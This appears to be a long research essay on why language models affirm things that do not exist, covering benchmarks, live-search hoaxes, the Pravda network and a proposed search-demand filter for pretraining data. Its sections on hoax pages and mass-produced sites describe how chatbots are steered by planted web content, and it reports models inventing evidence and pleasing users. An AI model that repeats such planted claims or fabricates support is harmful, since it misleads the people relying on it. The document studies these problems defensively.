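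The correction that there is no seahorse emoji needs a qualification. *Long time no sea* (Sephton, 2026) reports a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Japanese word processor, the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F, whose manual calls them emoji. The seahorse stands in for the dragon in a row of zodiac animals, because the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Very few people who remember a seahorse on their phones can have used this machine, so it doesn't explain their memory.

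### Sayings that nobody says

In April 2025 people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would explain almost any invented saying if they typed the word "meaning" after it. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) collected examples. The best known was "You can't lick a badger twice", which was explained as meaning that nobody falls for the same trick a second time.

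When a model explains a made-up saying, the claim that the saying is real comes mostly from the question. Asking what a saying means implies that it exists, and its words supply enough material for a plausible answer. Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Ziang Xiao, who attributes these answers to the way language models generate text by predicting the next word and to their tendency to please the user.

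Some of Slashdot's readers defended Google because a person on the street might also try to work out what "a loose dog won't surf" means. Guessing is reasonable, but Google was wrong to present its guess as an established meaning. One reader got a better answer from ChatGPT, which began with a note that the phrase wasn't in the usual dictionaries and then gave an interpretation. Another reported that Claude didn't recognise the invented sayings and replied with a request for context.

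It can also be hard to tell whether a saying is invented. One reader wrote, apparently as a joke, that AI was "acting like a hogshead in the duckpond". Another gave the phrase to a chatbot, which explained that a large barrel would be clumsy and disruptive in a small pond. The first reader then said that his grandfather really had used the expression, that "hogshead" meant a fool, and that "duckpond" could be swapped for anything. The chatbot's explanation was close to this meaning, even though it had wrongly taken "hogshead" to mean a barrel.

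Models also produce false sayings when the question doesn't suggest them. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test on Persian idioms and proverbs, asked models to supply idioms, and they sometimes gave a well-known one with a single word changed. These altered idioms look like inference from real ones, or perhaps just imperfect memory.

### When there is no page to copy

It is hard to tell from a few odd examples how often models would invent things if nobody had ever written about them. *PhantomBench* comes close to measuring this. Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen took real names apart and recombined the pieces to make new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" (from "Battle for" and "Wagner"), "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Delta Air train crash". They then searched for each name in Dolma, an open corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared even once, which removed 31,001 of 109,573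 candidates. After thinning out names built on the same pattern, they had 62,411.

They asked models directly whether each thing existed, and also asked what it was, when it happened and where. An answer counted as an error if the model treated the thing as real. These are some of the error rates for invented events, works and places, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
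|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

GPT-OSS rarely said that the invented things existed, but it gave locations for four in five of them. Someone who asked it only where the Delta Air train crash happened would think it believed the crash was real, but by the consistency standard for belief, it mostly didn't.

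Llama's low rates are less impressive than they look, because the models that most often declined questions about invented things also declined more questions about real ones. Answers that decline can also contain errors. Of the 64 such answers that Jung and Gonen read, 11 contained some other false statement, typically about a related subject.

The developers of most of these models used corpora other than Dolma, so a name missing from Dolma could still be in the training data. The exception is OLMo-7B, which was pretrained on that same version of Dolma. As a further check, Jung and Gonen had Gemini look up a sample of the names with Google. Gemini found signs that 4.6 per cent existed, and removing those hardly changed the results.

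A more serious problem is that some of the names are phrases a reader could reasonably interpret. For example, an English speaker can say what a "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" would be. People who rated a small sample found the invented events and works less specific than rare real ones. A few of the errors, especially on questions about meaning, may therefore be sensible readings of an odd phrase.

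These error rates can serve as a baseline. Suppose that somebody asked Gemini 3.6 Flash directly about nonexistent television seasons that content farms had announced, and it affirmed 30 per cent of them. It affirmed 9 per cent of the invented things in PhantomBench. If the two groups were alike in every other way, false pages would account for

(30 − 9) / 30 = 70 per cent

of the errors about seasons. The 30 per cent is invented, and the groups wouldn't really be alike. Models make more errors about names that sound more natural or that resemble the real name they came from, although both correlations are only about 0.2. A third season of a teen drama is a good deal more plausible than a triathlon at a shooting championship. A fair baseline would consist of equally plausible seasons that nobody ever wrote about.

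Across models and questions, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare real things, but only 0.31 with the rate for common real things. Models seem to treat something that doesn't exist much like something obscure. A content farm that writes about an obscure show is therefore writing about the kind of subject that models already have trouble distinguishing from an invented one.

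### How much the wording matters

PhantomBench changes the question from existence to attributes, which also changes what the model has to do. A cleaner way to isolate the effect of wording is to keep the claim the same and express it with more or less confidence. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. Applied to *Glass Harbour*, their five levels would look something like this:

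1. Is there a third season?
2. I think there's a third season, is that right?
3. What evidence shows that Netflix confirmed the third season?
4. Write an article about how Netflix confirmed the third season.
5. Write an article proving that Netflix confirmed the third season, and cite sources.

Averaged over all five levels, models that reasoned before answering left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged. When the question assumed the claim most strongly, the range was 37 to 70 per cent. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the increase must come from the request. Not all of the 26 to 42 per cent were endorsements of a falsehood, because the average includes neutral questions, which contain no assumption to challenge, and counts noncommittal answers as failures.

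Reasoning helped a little. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, rejected 55 per cent of the false claims with reasoning switched off and 67 per cent with it on. In PhantomBench, by contrast, reasoning models did worse than others on most questions about invented things, but the models compared may also differ in many other ways. Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so their comparison is the better guide. Even in PhantomBench, GPT-OSS made fewer errors with medium reasoning than with low, although with medium it often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

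To find out how reasoning goes wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models supported a false claim. Doubt appeared in the model's reasoning in 57 per cent of these cases. In 43 per cent, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, almost always in response to a request for an article.

The owner of a content farm would type requests like those. A model that wouldn't claim in conversation that season 3 exists might still write a page announcing it, with invented evidence, if the owner asked for one. Once the page is online, the false assumption in the owner's request has a published source, which other models can find through live search or learn from in training.

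The claims in this study were false in many ways, and most weren't about whether something exists. Many came from a game in which players tried to write false statements that would fool other people, so they were probably harder to reject than an ordinary user's mistakes. The study used models available in December 2025.

### Why not check the assumptions first?

One possible remedy is to have the model list the assumptions in a question, check each one and answer only if they are all true. Wang and colleagues tested several such methods and found that they caught more false assumptions but also rejected many true ones.

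Researchers traced most of the problems to the checking step by giving models a set of assumptions and asking whether each was true. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 94 per cent of false assumptions about people, places and other subjects from a public database, but accepted only 76 per cent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96 per cent of the false assumptions but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. It tended to treat claims it couldn't confirm as false.

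False assumptions are in the minority, at about 13 per cent of the chatbot questions that Wang and colleagues sampled. On that estimate, and with one assumption per question, Gemini's checks on the database questions would be right

0.13 × 94 + 0.87 × 76 ≈ 78 per cent

of the time. A checker that accepted every assumption without looking would be right 87 per cent of the time. For the cancer questions, Gemini's figure falls to 39 per cent. Wang and colleagues scored full answers as well, weighting them in the same way, and the best method on every benchmark was to let the model answer directly, with no special instructions about false assumptions.

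This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. Telling someone that a real show doesn't exist is annoying, while confirming a payment that no government has approved could cost them money. By the same arithmetic, checking would be worthwhile on the database questions if missing a false assumption were about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one, and on the cancer questions if it were nearly five times as bad. Wang and colleagues point out that false assumptions may be more common in medicine than in ordinary conversation, which would lower the figure for the cancer questions.

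This bias matters for tests that ask models about nonexistent seasons. A model that says season 3 of *Rebelde* doesn't exist may have learned that Netflix cancelled the show, or it may deny everything it can't confirm. Asking about obscure third seasons that do exist would distinguish these cases.

### A championship in South Dakota

Live search provides the clearest evidence because a new page can change an answer within hours. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when asked about hot-dog-eating reporters, but Claude did not.

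These models can't have learned about the championship in training, because their training ended before Germain wrote the article. They also couldn't have guessed his name and the venue from similar things. The question contributed by assuming that such a ranking existed, but only the article could have supplied its contents. The same reasoning applies to the Google update that Ray invented on her blog, including the detail about leftover pizza.

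Neither hoax relied on search demand. Unlike a content farm, a hoaxer can use any data void, even one that few people search for. Hardly anyone had been looking for hot-dog-eating reporters, so no other page competed with Germain's. Google (2024) gave a similar explanation for an earlier error, when its AI Overviews treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question. Practically nobody had asked this before screenshots of the answer spread, and there was little serious writing on the subject.

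A link beside an answer doesn't prove that the claim came from the linked page. In SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, reporters asked Google what "milk the thunder" means. The summary cited an article that never mentions the phrase but explains "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" separately. When the reporters repeated the search, Google cited different sources. No page had made the claim for the model to copy, but the model may have combined the two real sayings.

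Turning on search can also prevent errors. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helped commercial chatbots recognise that a name the researchers had invented wasn't real, probably because the search found nothing. This can't work for a nonexistent season that a content farm has written about, because the search finds the content farm's pages.

### A third or a twentieth?

The best-known argument about mass-produced pages and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers suspect that their purpose is to get those claims into chatbots' answers. They aren't typical content farms, because search demand and advertising don't explain why they exist.

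In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33 per cent repeated the false claim. One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Zelensky had not banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine.

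Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, got a much lower figure from a smaller test of four chatbots, in which 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots referred to a Pravda site in 8 per cent of the answers, and in most of those they warned that the claim was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mainly where better-known outlets had published little, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids and see little evidence that the network has manipulated the models.

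The two figures measure different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a user who wanted the falsehood, and about the same share of answers repeated it. The overall figure would be 33 per cent if the chatbots had granted every malicious request and got everything else right, or if they had refused every malicious request and repeated the claim in half of the other answers. On its own, it doesn't show what an ordinary user would have been told. NewsGuard had also picked claims that the network was known to have spread, which helps to find weak spots but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

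I expect Alyukov and colleagues' figure to be closer to the truth for someone asking about the war in general, but NewsGuard's may be closer for someone asking about an obscure claim that only the network has covered. A search for season 3 of *Rebelde* resembles the second case.

Neither test shows that the network changed what the models learned in training. Several of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that they used live search in at least those cases. To detect an effect of training, researchers would have to switch search off and compare how the models respond to the network's claims and to equally plausible claims it never published.

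### The disease that was two things at once

Bixonimania is harder to classify. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it in 2024 to see whether chatbots would accept a made-up disease. It supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She described it in blog posts and two fake research papers, which she filled with warnings that an attentive reader would notice. In one paper, she thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy, and she wrote in the text that the study was made up.

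Within weeks, chatbots including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the short delay suggests that the chatbots were using live search. But the pages stayed online, and other people began to write about the disease. A model trained in 2025 could have learned about it from the fake papers, and one trained in 2026 could have learned from news reports that it was a hoax. If a chatbot with search switched on now says the disease is real, the claim could come from any of the four origins.

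Comparing models from before and after the hoax, with search off and on, would separate most of them. This is what each origin predicts if it is the only one at work:

| Origin of the claim | Search off, trained before the hoax | Search off, trained after it | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in training | Denies the disease | Affirms it | Affirms it only if trained after the hoax |
| Inferred from similar diseases | Affirms it | Affirms it | Affirms it |
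| Taken from the question | Affirms it only if the question assumes it | The same | The same |
| Found by live search | Denies it | Denies it | Affirms it |

Results from real models would be harder to interpret, because newer models also get better post-training, which may lead them to deny that bixonimania exists. Testing the models on a dozen other invented diseases, with equally convincing names but no pages about them, would help correct for this. If a newer model affirmed bixonimania more often than the other invented diseases, it probably learned about it from the hoax.

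The symptoms in a model's answer also help show where the claim came from. In medicine, "mania" refers to a mental state, so an answer based only on the name would probably describe a psychiatric disorder. If the answer mentions eyelids and blue light with search switched off, and the user didn't supply those details, the model's training data almost certainly included some version of Thunström's text.

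### Tracing an answer to its source

When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it directly instead of relying on such clues. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, using an extended version of the search engine that Jung and Gonen used to look for their invented names in Dolma.

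Suppose that an OLMo model, without live search, says that "Glass Harbour season 3 will premiere on 14 March". A match in the corpus for "will premiere on 14 March" alone would mean little, since many shows have premiered on that day. A match that includes the title would lead to a page about the season, and anyone could then check whether a content farm had published it. Finding no match would be less informative, because the tool may miss a page that says "arrives" instead of "will premiere". Searching the corpus for the title would find such pages, and would also show how many pages announce the season and how many report its cancellation.

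A match shows that the claim was available to the model. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without the page, because it might have inferred the season anyway. The direct way to find out is to remove the pages and train the model again, which is very expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the false answer, the influence of a page z is approximately

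influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) is the training penalty on the page. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the penalty larger, so the minus sign turns it into the direction that training on the page favours. H describes how the penalty on the whole corpus curves around the current weights, and its inverse shrinks changes that would spoil the model's predictions elsewhere. Multiplying by ∇f then shows whether the remaining change makes the false answer more or less likely. A positive result means that the page pushed the model towards it.

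Grosse and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, applied an approximate version of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. For a false release date, it would therefore make sense to add up the influence of all the farm pages and compare it with that of pages about other shows. If most of the total came from pages about *Elite* and *Sex Education* getting third seasons, the model had probably generalised from those shows, even if a farm page in the corpus made the same claim.

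Outside researchers can't use either tool on GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, because both need the training data and influence functions also need the weights. That rules out most of the chatbots in the famous cases. Vogel's analysis, PhantomBench and the tests of false presuppositions didn't trace any false existence claim to a content farm's page in training data, and they weren't designed to. The claims about the hot-dog championship and Ray's update can be traced to particular false pages, but those pages reached the chatbots through live search, and were written as tests by a journalist and a search specialist.

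## Could data about search demand be used to filter these pages out?

Content farms choose their subjects from search data, so a developer with the same data might be able to use popular searches to identify the pages that farms wrote for them. Nobody seems to have tested this on a pretraining corpus. A search of recent work on training data found no such filter, even where researchers combine many signals. In *AutoData* (2026), an AI agent designs rules for choosing pages using four kinds of information about each one, none of which is search demand: word statistics, category labels, how predictable a reference model finds the text, and a language model's notes on matters such as factual accuracy.

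Yandex, the Russian search company, uses search demand to choose which pages to include rather than which to filter out. Its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that the training data includes pages that Yandex's search engine returned for users' queries, and that Yandex then filters these pages for quality. This is a sensible way to teach a model what people ask about, but when people search for something that doesn't exist, the search engine may return mostly content farms.

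### How search engines have used popular queries

Search engines have long used query data against spam. The survey *Adversarial Web Search* describes a method that treats a page as suspicious if it contains an unusually large share of the most popular queries. This might catch the *Rebelde* page, which ends with a list of search phrases. Chellapilla and Chickering, in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, found that the amount of cloaking in search results, where a site shows the search engine one page and visitors another, depends on how popular a query is and how much advertising money it brings in. Ferragina (2008), in *Query-Log mining for detecting spam-attracting queries*, describes a method of finding the queries that attract spam.

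The closest precedent is *deSEO*, in which John, Yu and colleagues used Bing's data to test a system for finding hacked websites. In 2010 attackers broke into about 5,000 sites and added millions of pages that targeted popular search phrases and led visitors to fake antivirus software. The attackers used 2,018 of the 2,125 phrases that Google listed as trending over four months.

John and colleagues started with more than 100 billion web addresses from September 2010 and selected the 1,481,766 that contained a trending phrase, leaving out the 10,000 most popular sites. They then kept only the 366,767 addresses whose format was new for the site, and sorted the sites into 290 groups by the form of their addresses. In 14 groups, the pages were so alike that a program had probably made them. The researchers checked these 14 by hand and found that nine of the groups were malicious.

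They repeated this with addresses from January 2011. Across the two months, trending phrases matched 4.7 million addresses, and the system identified 15,482 of them as malicious, or about one in 300. It must have missed some, but most pages on trending subjects were probably harmless. Search demand helped to narrow down which pages to check, but most of the filtering happened in the later steps.

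One of those steps relies on a hacked shop suddenly starting to publish pages unlike its old ones. It wouldn't work for content farms, which have published the same kind of page all along.

### Designing a filter for nonexistent things

A filter for false existence claims could start by comparing page titles with a list of popular queries. The title "Glass Harbour Season 3: Release Date, Cast and Plot" completely matches the query "glass harbour season 3" because it contains all four words. A chatbot can reword the article freely, but the publisher will lose searchers if the title leaves out "season 3". John and colleagues make the same point about keywords in web addresses.

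The list would have to include fairly unpopular queries, because a list of only the biggest would miss many of the searches where ad-filled sites are most likely to appear. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) spent nine months tracking such sites that targeted trending searches. The sites appeared in the results for 60 per cent of the terms that peaked at under 1,000 searches a day, but for only 17.4 per cent of those that peaked at over 100,000.

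The program would next count how many unrelated sites have a page with nearly the same title. It should count sites with the same owner or advertising account only once, since one publisher may run dozens.

The filter would also check whether the pages appeared after a rise in searches. When a studio announces a season, news articles and searches appear at about the same time. If fans search for weeks without any announcement, and then thirty sites publish release dates, the sites are probably responding to the searches.

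The available dates are often too imprecise for this. Moore and colleagues cite a finding that blogs pick up a news story about two and a half hours after traditional media, but the Google figures they used for relative popularity were weekly. FineWeb2's 96 crawls cover about twelve years, an average of one every six or seven weeks. Some false pages also come before the searches, as Whenetflix.com's date for *Griselda* did. The filter could use timing as supporting evidence but shouldn't require it.

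The last step is to check whether a reference source lists the thing as real. For a television season, the source could be an episode database, and for a payment, the website of the agency that would pay it. Researchers have used a knowledge graph in a similar way to check medical answers. An ordinary web corpus, which *PhantomBench* uses to check its invented names, can't be the reference source here because the content farms' own pages would make a nonexistent season look real.

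Such a filter would fit into current pipelines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus built from 245 billion raw pages, each with a set of quality scores. The developers test rules with one or two conditions, select one to apply, and then test the rules again on the remaining pages. "In high demand and not attested" would be one such rule.

### Why demand isn't enough

People who write honest, useful pages also look at what others search for. A page on how to reset a popular router matches thousands of searches, and so does Kasey Moore's report that Netflix had cancelled *Rebelde*. Dozens of newspapers may publish nearly the same headline on the day of an election.

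The *Fashion Crimes* data show that search demand is a weak sign of low quality. Of 182,741 sites in the search results, 6,558 appeared for at least twenty trending terms. The researchers checked a random sample of 363 of these by hand and classed only 44, or 12 per cent, as made for advertising. They also trained a program to recognise such sites. Adding the number of trending terms each site appeared for didn't make the program more accurate. It did best when it used the number of links to other pages on the site, the number of links to other sites, and whether the site had advertisements.

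The 12 per cent excludes poor articles on trending subjects that seemed human-written, because counting them would have produced too many false positives. The *Rebelde* page would probably have been one of the excluded articles.

### How many flagged pages would be false?

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000,000 pages, of which 20,000 make a false existence claim. A rule based on demand catches 60 per cent of the false pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

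0.60 × 20,000 = 12,000 false pages

0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000 other pages

All the rates in this example are invented. Only about 20 per cent of the 61,000 flagged pages are false. Suppose that an attestation check keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the false pages and 10 per cent of the others. That leaves 10,800 false pages and 4,900 others still flagged, so 69 per cent of the remaining flagged pages are false. The filter has caught 54 per cent of the original 20,000 false pages.

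The same result can be calculated with odds. Before any test, there is one false page for every 49 others. Each test multiplies the odds by the rate at which it flags false pages divided by the rate at which it flags others:

1/49 × 60/5 × 90/10 ≈ 2.2

or 2.2 false pages for every other page. Multiplying like this assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. An honest page that matches a popular search must be no more likely to fail the attestation check than any other honest page.

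It is doubtful that only 10 per cent of the flagged honest pages would fail the check, because a newly announced season attracts many searches and may not be in the database yet. If 40 per cent failed, 19,600 honest pages would keep their flags, and only 36 per cent of the pages still flagged would be false.

The starting figure of 2 per cent is probably too high as well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a language model to judge 10,000 real documents and found a factual error in 1.81 per cent. The model may have missed errors about obscure subjects, but it was looking for errors of every kind, and false claims that something exists must be much rarer. If only 1,000 pages in a million were false, the odds after both tests would be 108/999, so about one flagged page in ten would be false. The filter would then need another step, in which a language model reads each flagged page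 and decides whether the page says that the thing exists.

This last step is affordable only because the others come first. *Olmo 3* (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents, and its basic rules and English filter left about 54 billion. Šuppa and colleagues' tests on existing metadata ran in under a second, but they found that having a language model classify short extracts cost $3.42 per thousand documents. At that price, classifying all 54 billion would cost about $186 million. In the example with 20,000 false pages, the two tests leave 1.57 per cent of the corpus, which would cost about $2.9 million to classify.

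Yandex saved computing time in the same way when it selected factual pages. Running its largest classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so it first used classifiers that needed less computing time, then ran the largest one on only about 5 per cent of the pages. This kept about 95 per cent of the relevant documents.

### Where would the search data come from?

Outsiders can get only rough figures for most searches. Moore and colleagues combined two of Google's free tools. One estimated how often people searched for a phrase in an average month, and the other showed how its popularity changed from week to week relative to its average. Suppose that a phrase had 3,000 searches in an average month and was five times as popular as usual in its best week. Its peak rate would then be

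3,000 × 5 = 15,000 searches a month

Neither tool would have been enough alone, since one gives a monthly average, which hides a short peak, and the other gives a relative figure, not the number of searches.

Companies also sell estimates of search volume, mainly to marketers who look up phrases they already have in mind. A filter would need figures for millions of phrases. If each figure cost a tenth of a cent, a price invented for illustration, ten million would cost $10,000, far less than training a large model costs. Getting permission to download that many figures and knowing which phrases to look up may be harder than paying for them.

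Public collections of real queries are old, small or hard to use. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) drew 50,000 queries from Natural Questions, which dates from 2019 and has nothing about shows released since. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has released a much larger log, which *Towards Better Web Search Performance* (2023) describes as 2,000 files of about 500 megabytes each. The log contains processed tokens instead of the original words, so a developer can't simply compare its queries with page titles.

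Search companies have much better data. John and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, had a sample of more than a billion queries from one month. Google, Microsoft and Yandex also train language models, so they could build this filter more easily than anyone else.

Search data is harder to get for old crawls and small languages. Filtering a page from 2016 requires search data from 2016, but Google's list of trending searches changed every hour in 2010, so both groups of researchers had to save it as it appeared. In a language like Slovak, many phrases that content farms target may have too few searches for a tool to report.

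A developer could also estimate demand from the corpus itself. If forty unrelated sites have a page about the release date of the same season, their owners presumably expect people to search for it. This method needs no outside data and works for any language or year. It measures what publishers think people want rather than what people search for, but that may be good enough, because the filter has to detect publishers' behaviour.

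### Would publishers avoid the filter?

Content farms earn money from visitors, and a filter on training data doesn't reduce their visits, so most would have no reason to evade it even if they knew about it. This is an advantage over a search engine's spam filter, which publishers constantly try to defeat.

If a search engine used the same rule to rank pages, publishers could remove popular phrases from their titles and addresses. John and colleagues point out that attackers who did this would rank lower and get fewer clicks. Publishers could more easily vary the wording of titles so that no two sites looked alike.

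People who want to influence chatbots have more reason to avoid the filter, but many of them don't follow search demand anyway. The Pravda network and the hot-dog hoax would probably have passed the demand rule. John and colleagues found malicious links in Google's results for 27 of 60 non-trending phrases that attackers had chosen, compared with 16 of 60 trending phrases. The comparison is biased because they picked the attackers' 60 phrases at random from malicious addresses their system had already found, but it still shows that spammers can do well without trending subjects.

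The falling cost of writing is a bigger problem for the filter. A publisher who pays ten cents a page can cover every show, including those that hardly anyone searches for. As more publishers do this, search demand will become a worse predictor of which topics have false pages.

Automated searches also distort the data. *Adversarial Web Search* cites a study of a 2006 query log in which programs produced about 90 per cent of the hundred largest sessions. Spammers' own software can make a phrase look more popular, because it searches for the phrase to collect material for a page about it. John and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the hacked servers had sent queries to Bing in one month, compared with less than 5 per cent of the 500 most popular websites.

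### Corrections, fiction and new releases

A page that says there is no third season of *Glass Harbour* matches the same searches as the false pages, and it also fails the attestation check because the season doesn't exist. A filter based only on a page's subject would therefore treat it like the false pages. The same would happen to the AARP article about stimulus checks.

Losing the corrections could cancel out the benefit. The simple counting model of belief, with ten imaginary texts on each side, puts the probability that the season exists at

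(F + 10) / (F + T + 20)

where F is the number of false pages and T the number of true ones. With 50 false pages and 10 corrections, the estimate is 75 per cent. If the filter removes 54 per cent of the false pages and none of the corrections, it falls to 62 per cent. If the filter also removes 60 per cent of the corrections, it falls only to 70. If it removes all ten, the estimate rises to 77 per cent, slightly worse than with no filter at all.

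The filter therefore has to check what a page says about the thing people searched for. Bobby's article would still be difficult to filter, because the text contradicts the headline's claim that a payment is coming. A developer could delete the headline and keep the rest.

Corrections may also be less useful to a model than to a reader. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe the claim. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. A debunking page that retells a rumour at length might likewise do more to spread it than to correct it. A short report that Netflix has cancelled a show doesn't retell a false story, so it should be safer to keep.

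Fiction describes nonexistent things on purpose, but most of it would pass the filter because few novels have titles that match a popular search. Fans' ideas for sequels are an exception. The wiki page about *Encanto 2*, a film that doesn't exist, matched a real search but was never meant to deceive anyone. Deleting it would do little harm. Novels that pass the filter could still mislead a model. A commenter on the researchers' post *Negation Neglect* asked what would happen if a novel gave Sheeran an Olympic medal and nobody online ever wrote that he hadn't won one.

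A developer has an advantage over a search engine in judging pages about new things. The search engine has to rank a page about an unconfirmed season today, while the developer may be looking at a page that is several years old. If a 2022 page announces a season and no database lists it in 2026, the page was almost certainly wrong, or the studio changed its mind. This check doesn't work for pages from the last year or so of a corpus, so the developer could leave them unflagged and check them again before training the next model.

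### What should happen to a flagged page?

Deletion is the simplest choice. In the worked example, it would remove 4,900 honest pages, or 0.5 per cent of those in the corpus. That loss is small compared with the 76 per cent of documents that Olmo 3's basic rules remove. It matters only because it is concentrated in particular subjects, where the deleted pages may have been the only accurate ones.

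*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, which is some evidence that bad pages aren't worth deleting. But a model can perform well in general and still have a false belief about *Glass Harbour*, so this is a weak argument for keeping the false pages.

Down-weighting means training on a flagged page less often. If the developer includes each flagged page with a probability of one in five, the 10,800 false pages become 2,160 on average, and the 4,900 honest ones become 980. This suits pages that the filter is unsure about. A milder version is to keep only one copy of each flagged page. In a corpus like FineWeb, which keeps copies from different crawls, this could remove most of the repetition.

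Labelling keeps every page and marks the doubtful ones. *propella-1* (2026) labels pages for commercial bias, among other things, on a five-step scale from none to pure marketing. The *Glass Harbour* page would probably be rated as having little commercial bias, because its text doesn't promote a product. The advertisements that pay for it are elsewhere on the page, and text extraction removes most of them. The page would therefore need a label that directly marks its subject as unattested.

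Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that such labels may not work. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that models kept their false beliefs even when the documents repeated the warning many times, or presented the claim as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, the models still picked Sheeran by a "massive margin". However, these models were fine-tuned on only a few claims. In pretraining, the same label would appear on millions of pages, and a model might learn what it means, as models have done with site names.

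Adding text that states the truth worked better in the same experiments, though not well. When the documents included a specific correction, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, the models' average rate of belief in the six claims was 39.9 per cent. For a season that doesn't exist, the best equivalent is to state what does exist, such as that *Rebelde* ran for two seasons and sixteen episodes.

Yandex has tried adding factual text on a large scale. In short training runs, it used encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a test. A model trained repeatedly on the original pages scored 59.5 per cent, and adding rewritten versions and questions with answers raised this by 6.9 points. The gains mostly disappeared in a much longer run. Yandex attributed this to the larger corpus, in which each fact made up a smaller share of the text, and rewrote a much wider range of pages to restore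 some of the benefit. A developer might therefore have to state the number of seasons for every show many times and in many different ways.

The wording of such text can have side effects. Yandex found that when its synthetic answers about people's ages always included dates of birth, the model sometimes gave a date when asked for an age. Thousands of sentences of the form "there is no season 3" might similarly teach a model to deny real third seasons. Varying the wording removed the effect in Yandex's examples. It would be safer still not to write denials automatically, since nearly a third of the flagged pages in the worked example are honest, and some of those describe real things.

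The best choice is probably to delete pages whose text a language model has classified as false and to down-weight the rest. Adding a list of the seasons that do exist would help in both cases, and carries little risk if the reference source is good.

### The experiment that would settle it

An easy first step would be to replace the invented catch rates with measured ones. Researchers could read every page in FineWeb about a few hundred cancelled shows, then run the filter on those pages. This would show how many false pages the filter catches and how many accurate ones it wrongly flags, but not whether removing the flagged pages changes a model's beliefs.

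To find that out, researchers would have to train matched models with and without the flagged pages. A good way to do this is to choose 1,000 nonexistent things that flagged pages describe as real and divide them at random into two sets, X and Y. Model 1 trains without the flagged pages about X, and model 2 without those about Y. Everything else stays the same, and other pages of the same type and length replace the missing ones. If A₁(Y) is the share of the things in Y that model 1 says exist, and so on, the effect of the pages is

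½ × [(A₁(Y) − A₁(X)) + (A₂(X) − A₂(Y))]

Suppose model 1 affirms 30 per cent of Y and 20 per cent of X, while model 2 affirms 22 per cent of Y and 28 per cent of X. The pages then raise the rate by 8 points. If one set happens to sound more plausible, the difference cancels out, because each set's pages are in the training data of only one model.

If each set had 500 things and about a fifth of the answers affirmed them, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, not counting random differences between training runs. An 8-point effect would be easy to detect, but a 2-point effect would not.

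The models would also need questions about three other groups:

- Equally plausible nonexistent things that no page in the corpus mentions. Their rate shows how often a model invents a season by analogy.
- Real things whose honest pages the filter flagged by mistake, divided between the two models in the same way. They show how much true knowledge the filter removes.
- Obscure real things with no flagged pages. A model that denies these as well may have learned to deny everything unfamiliar.

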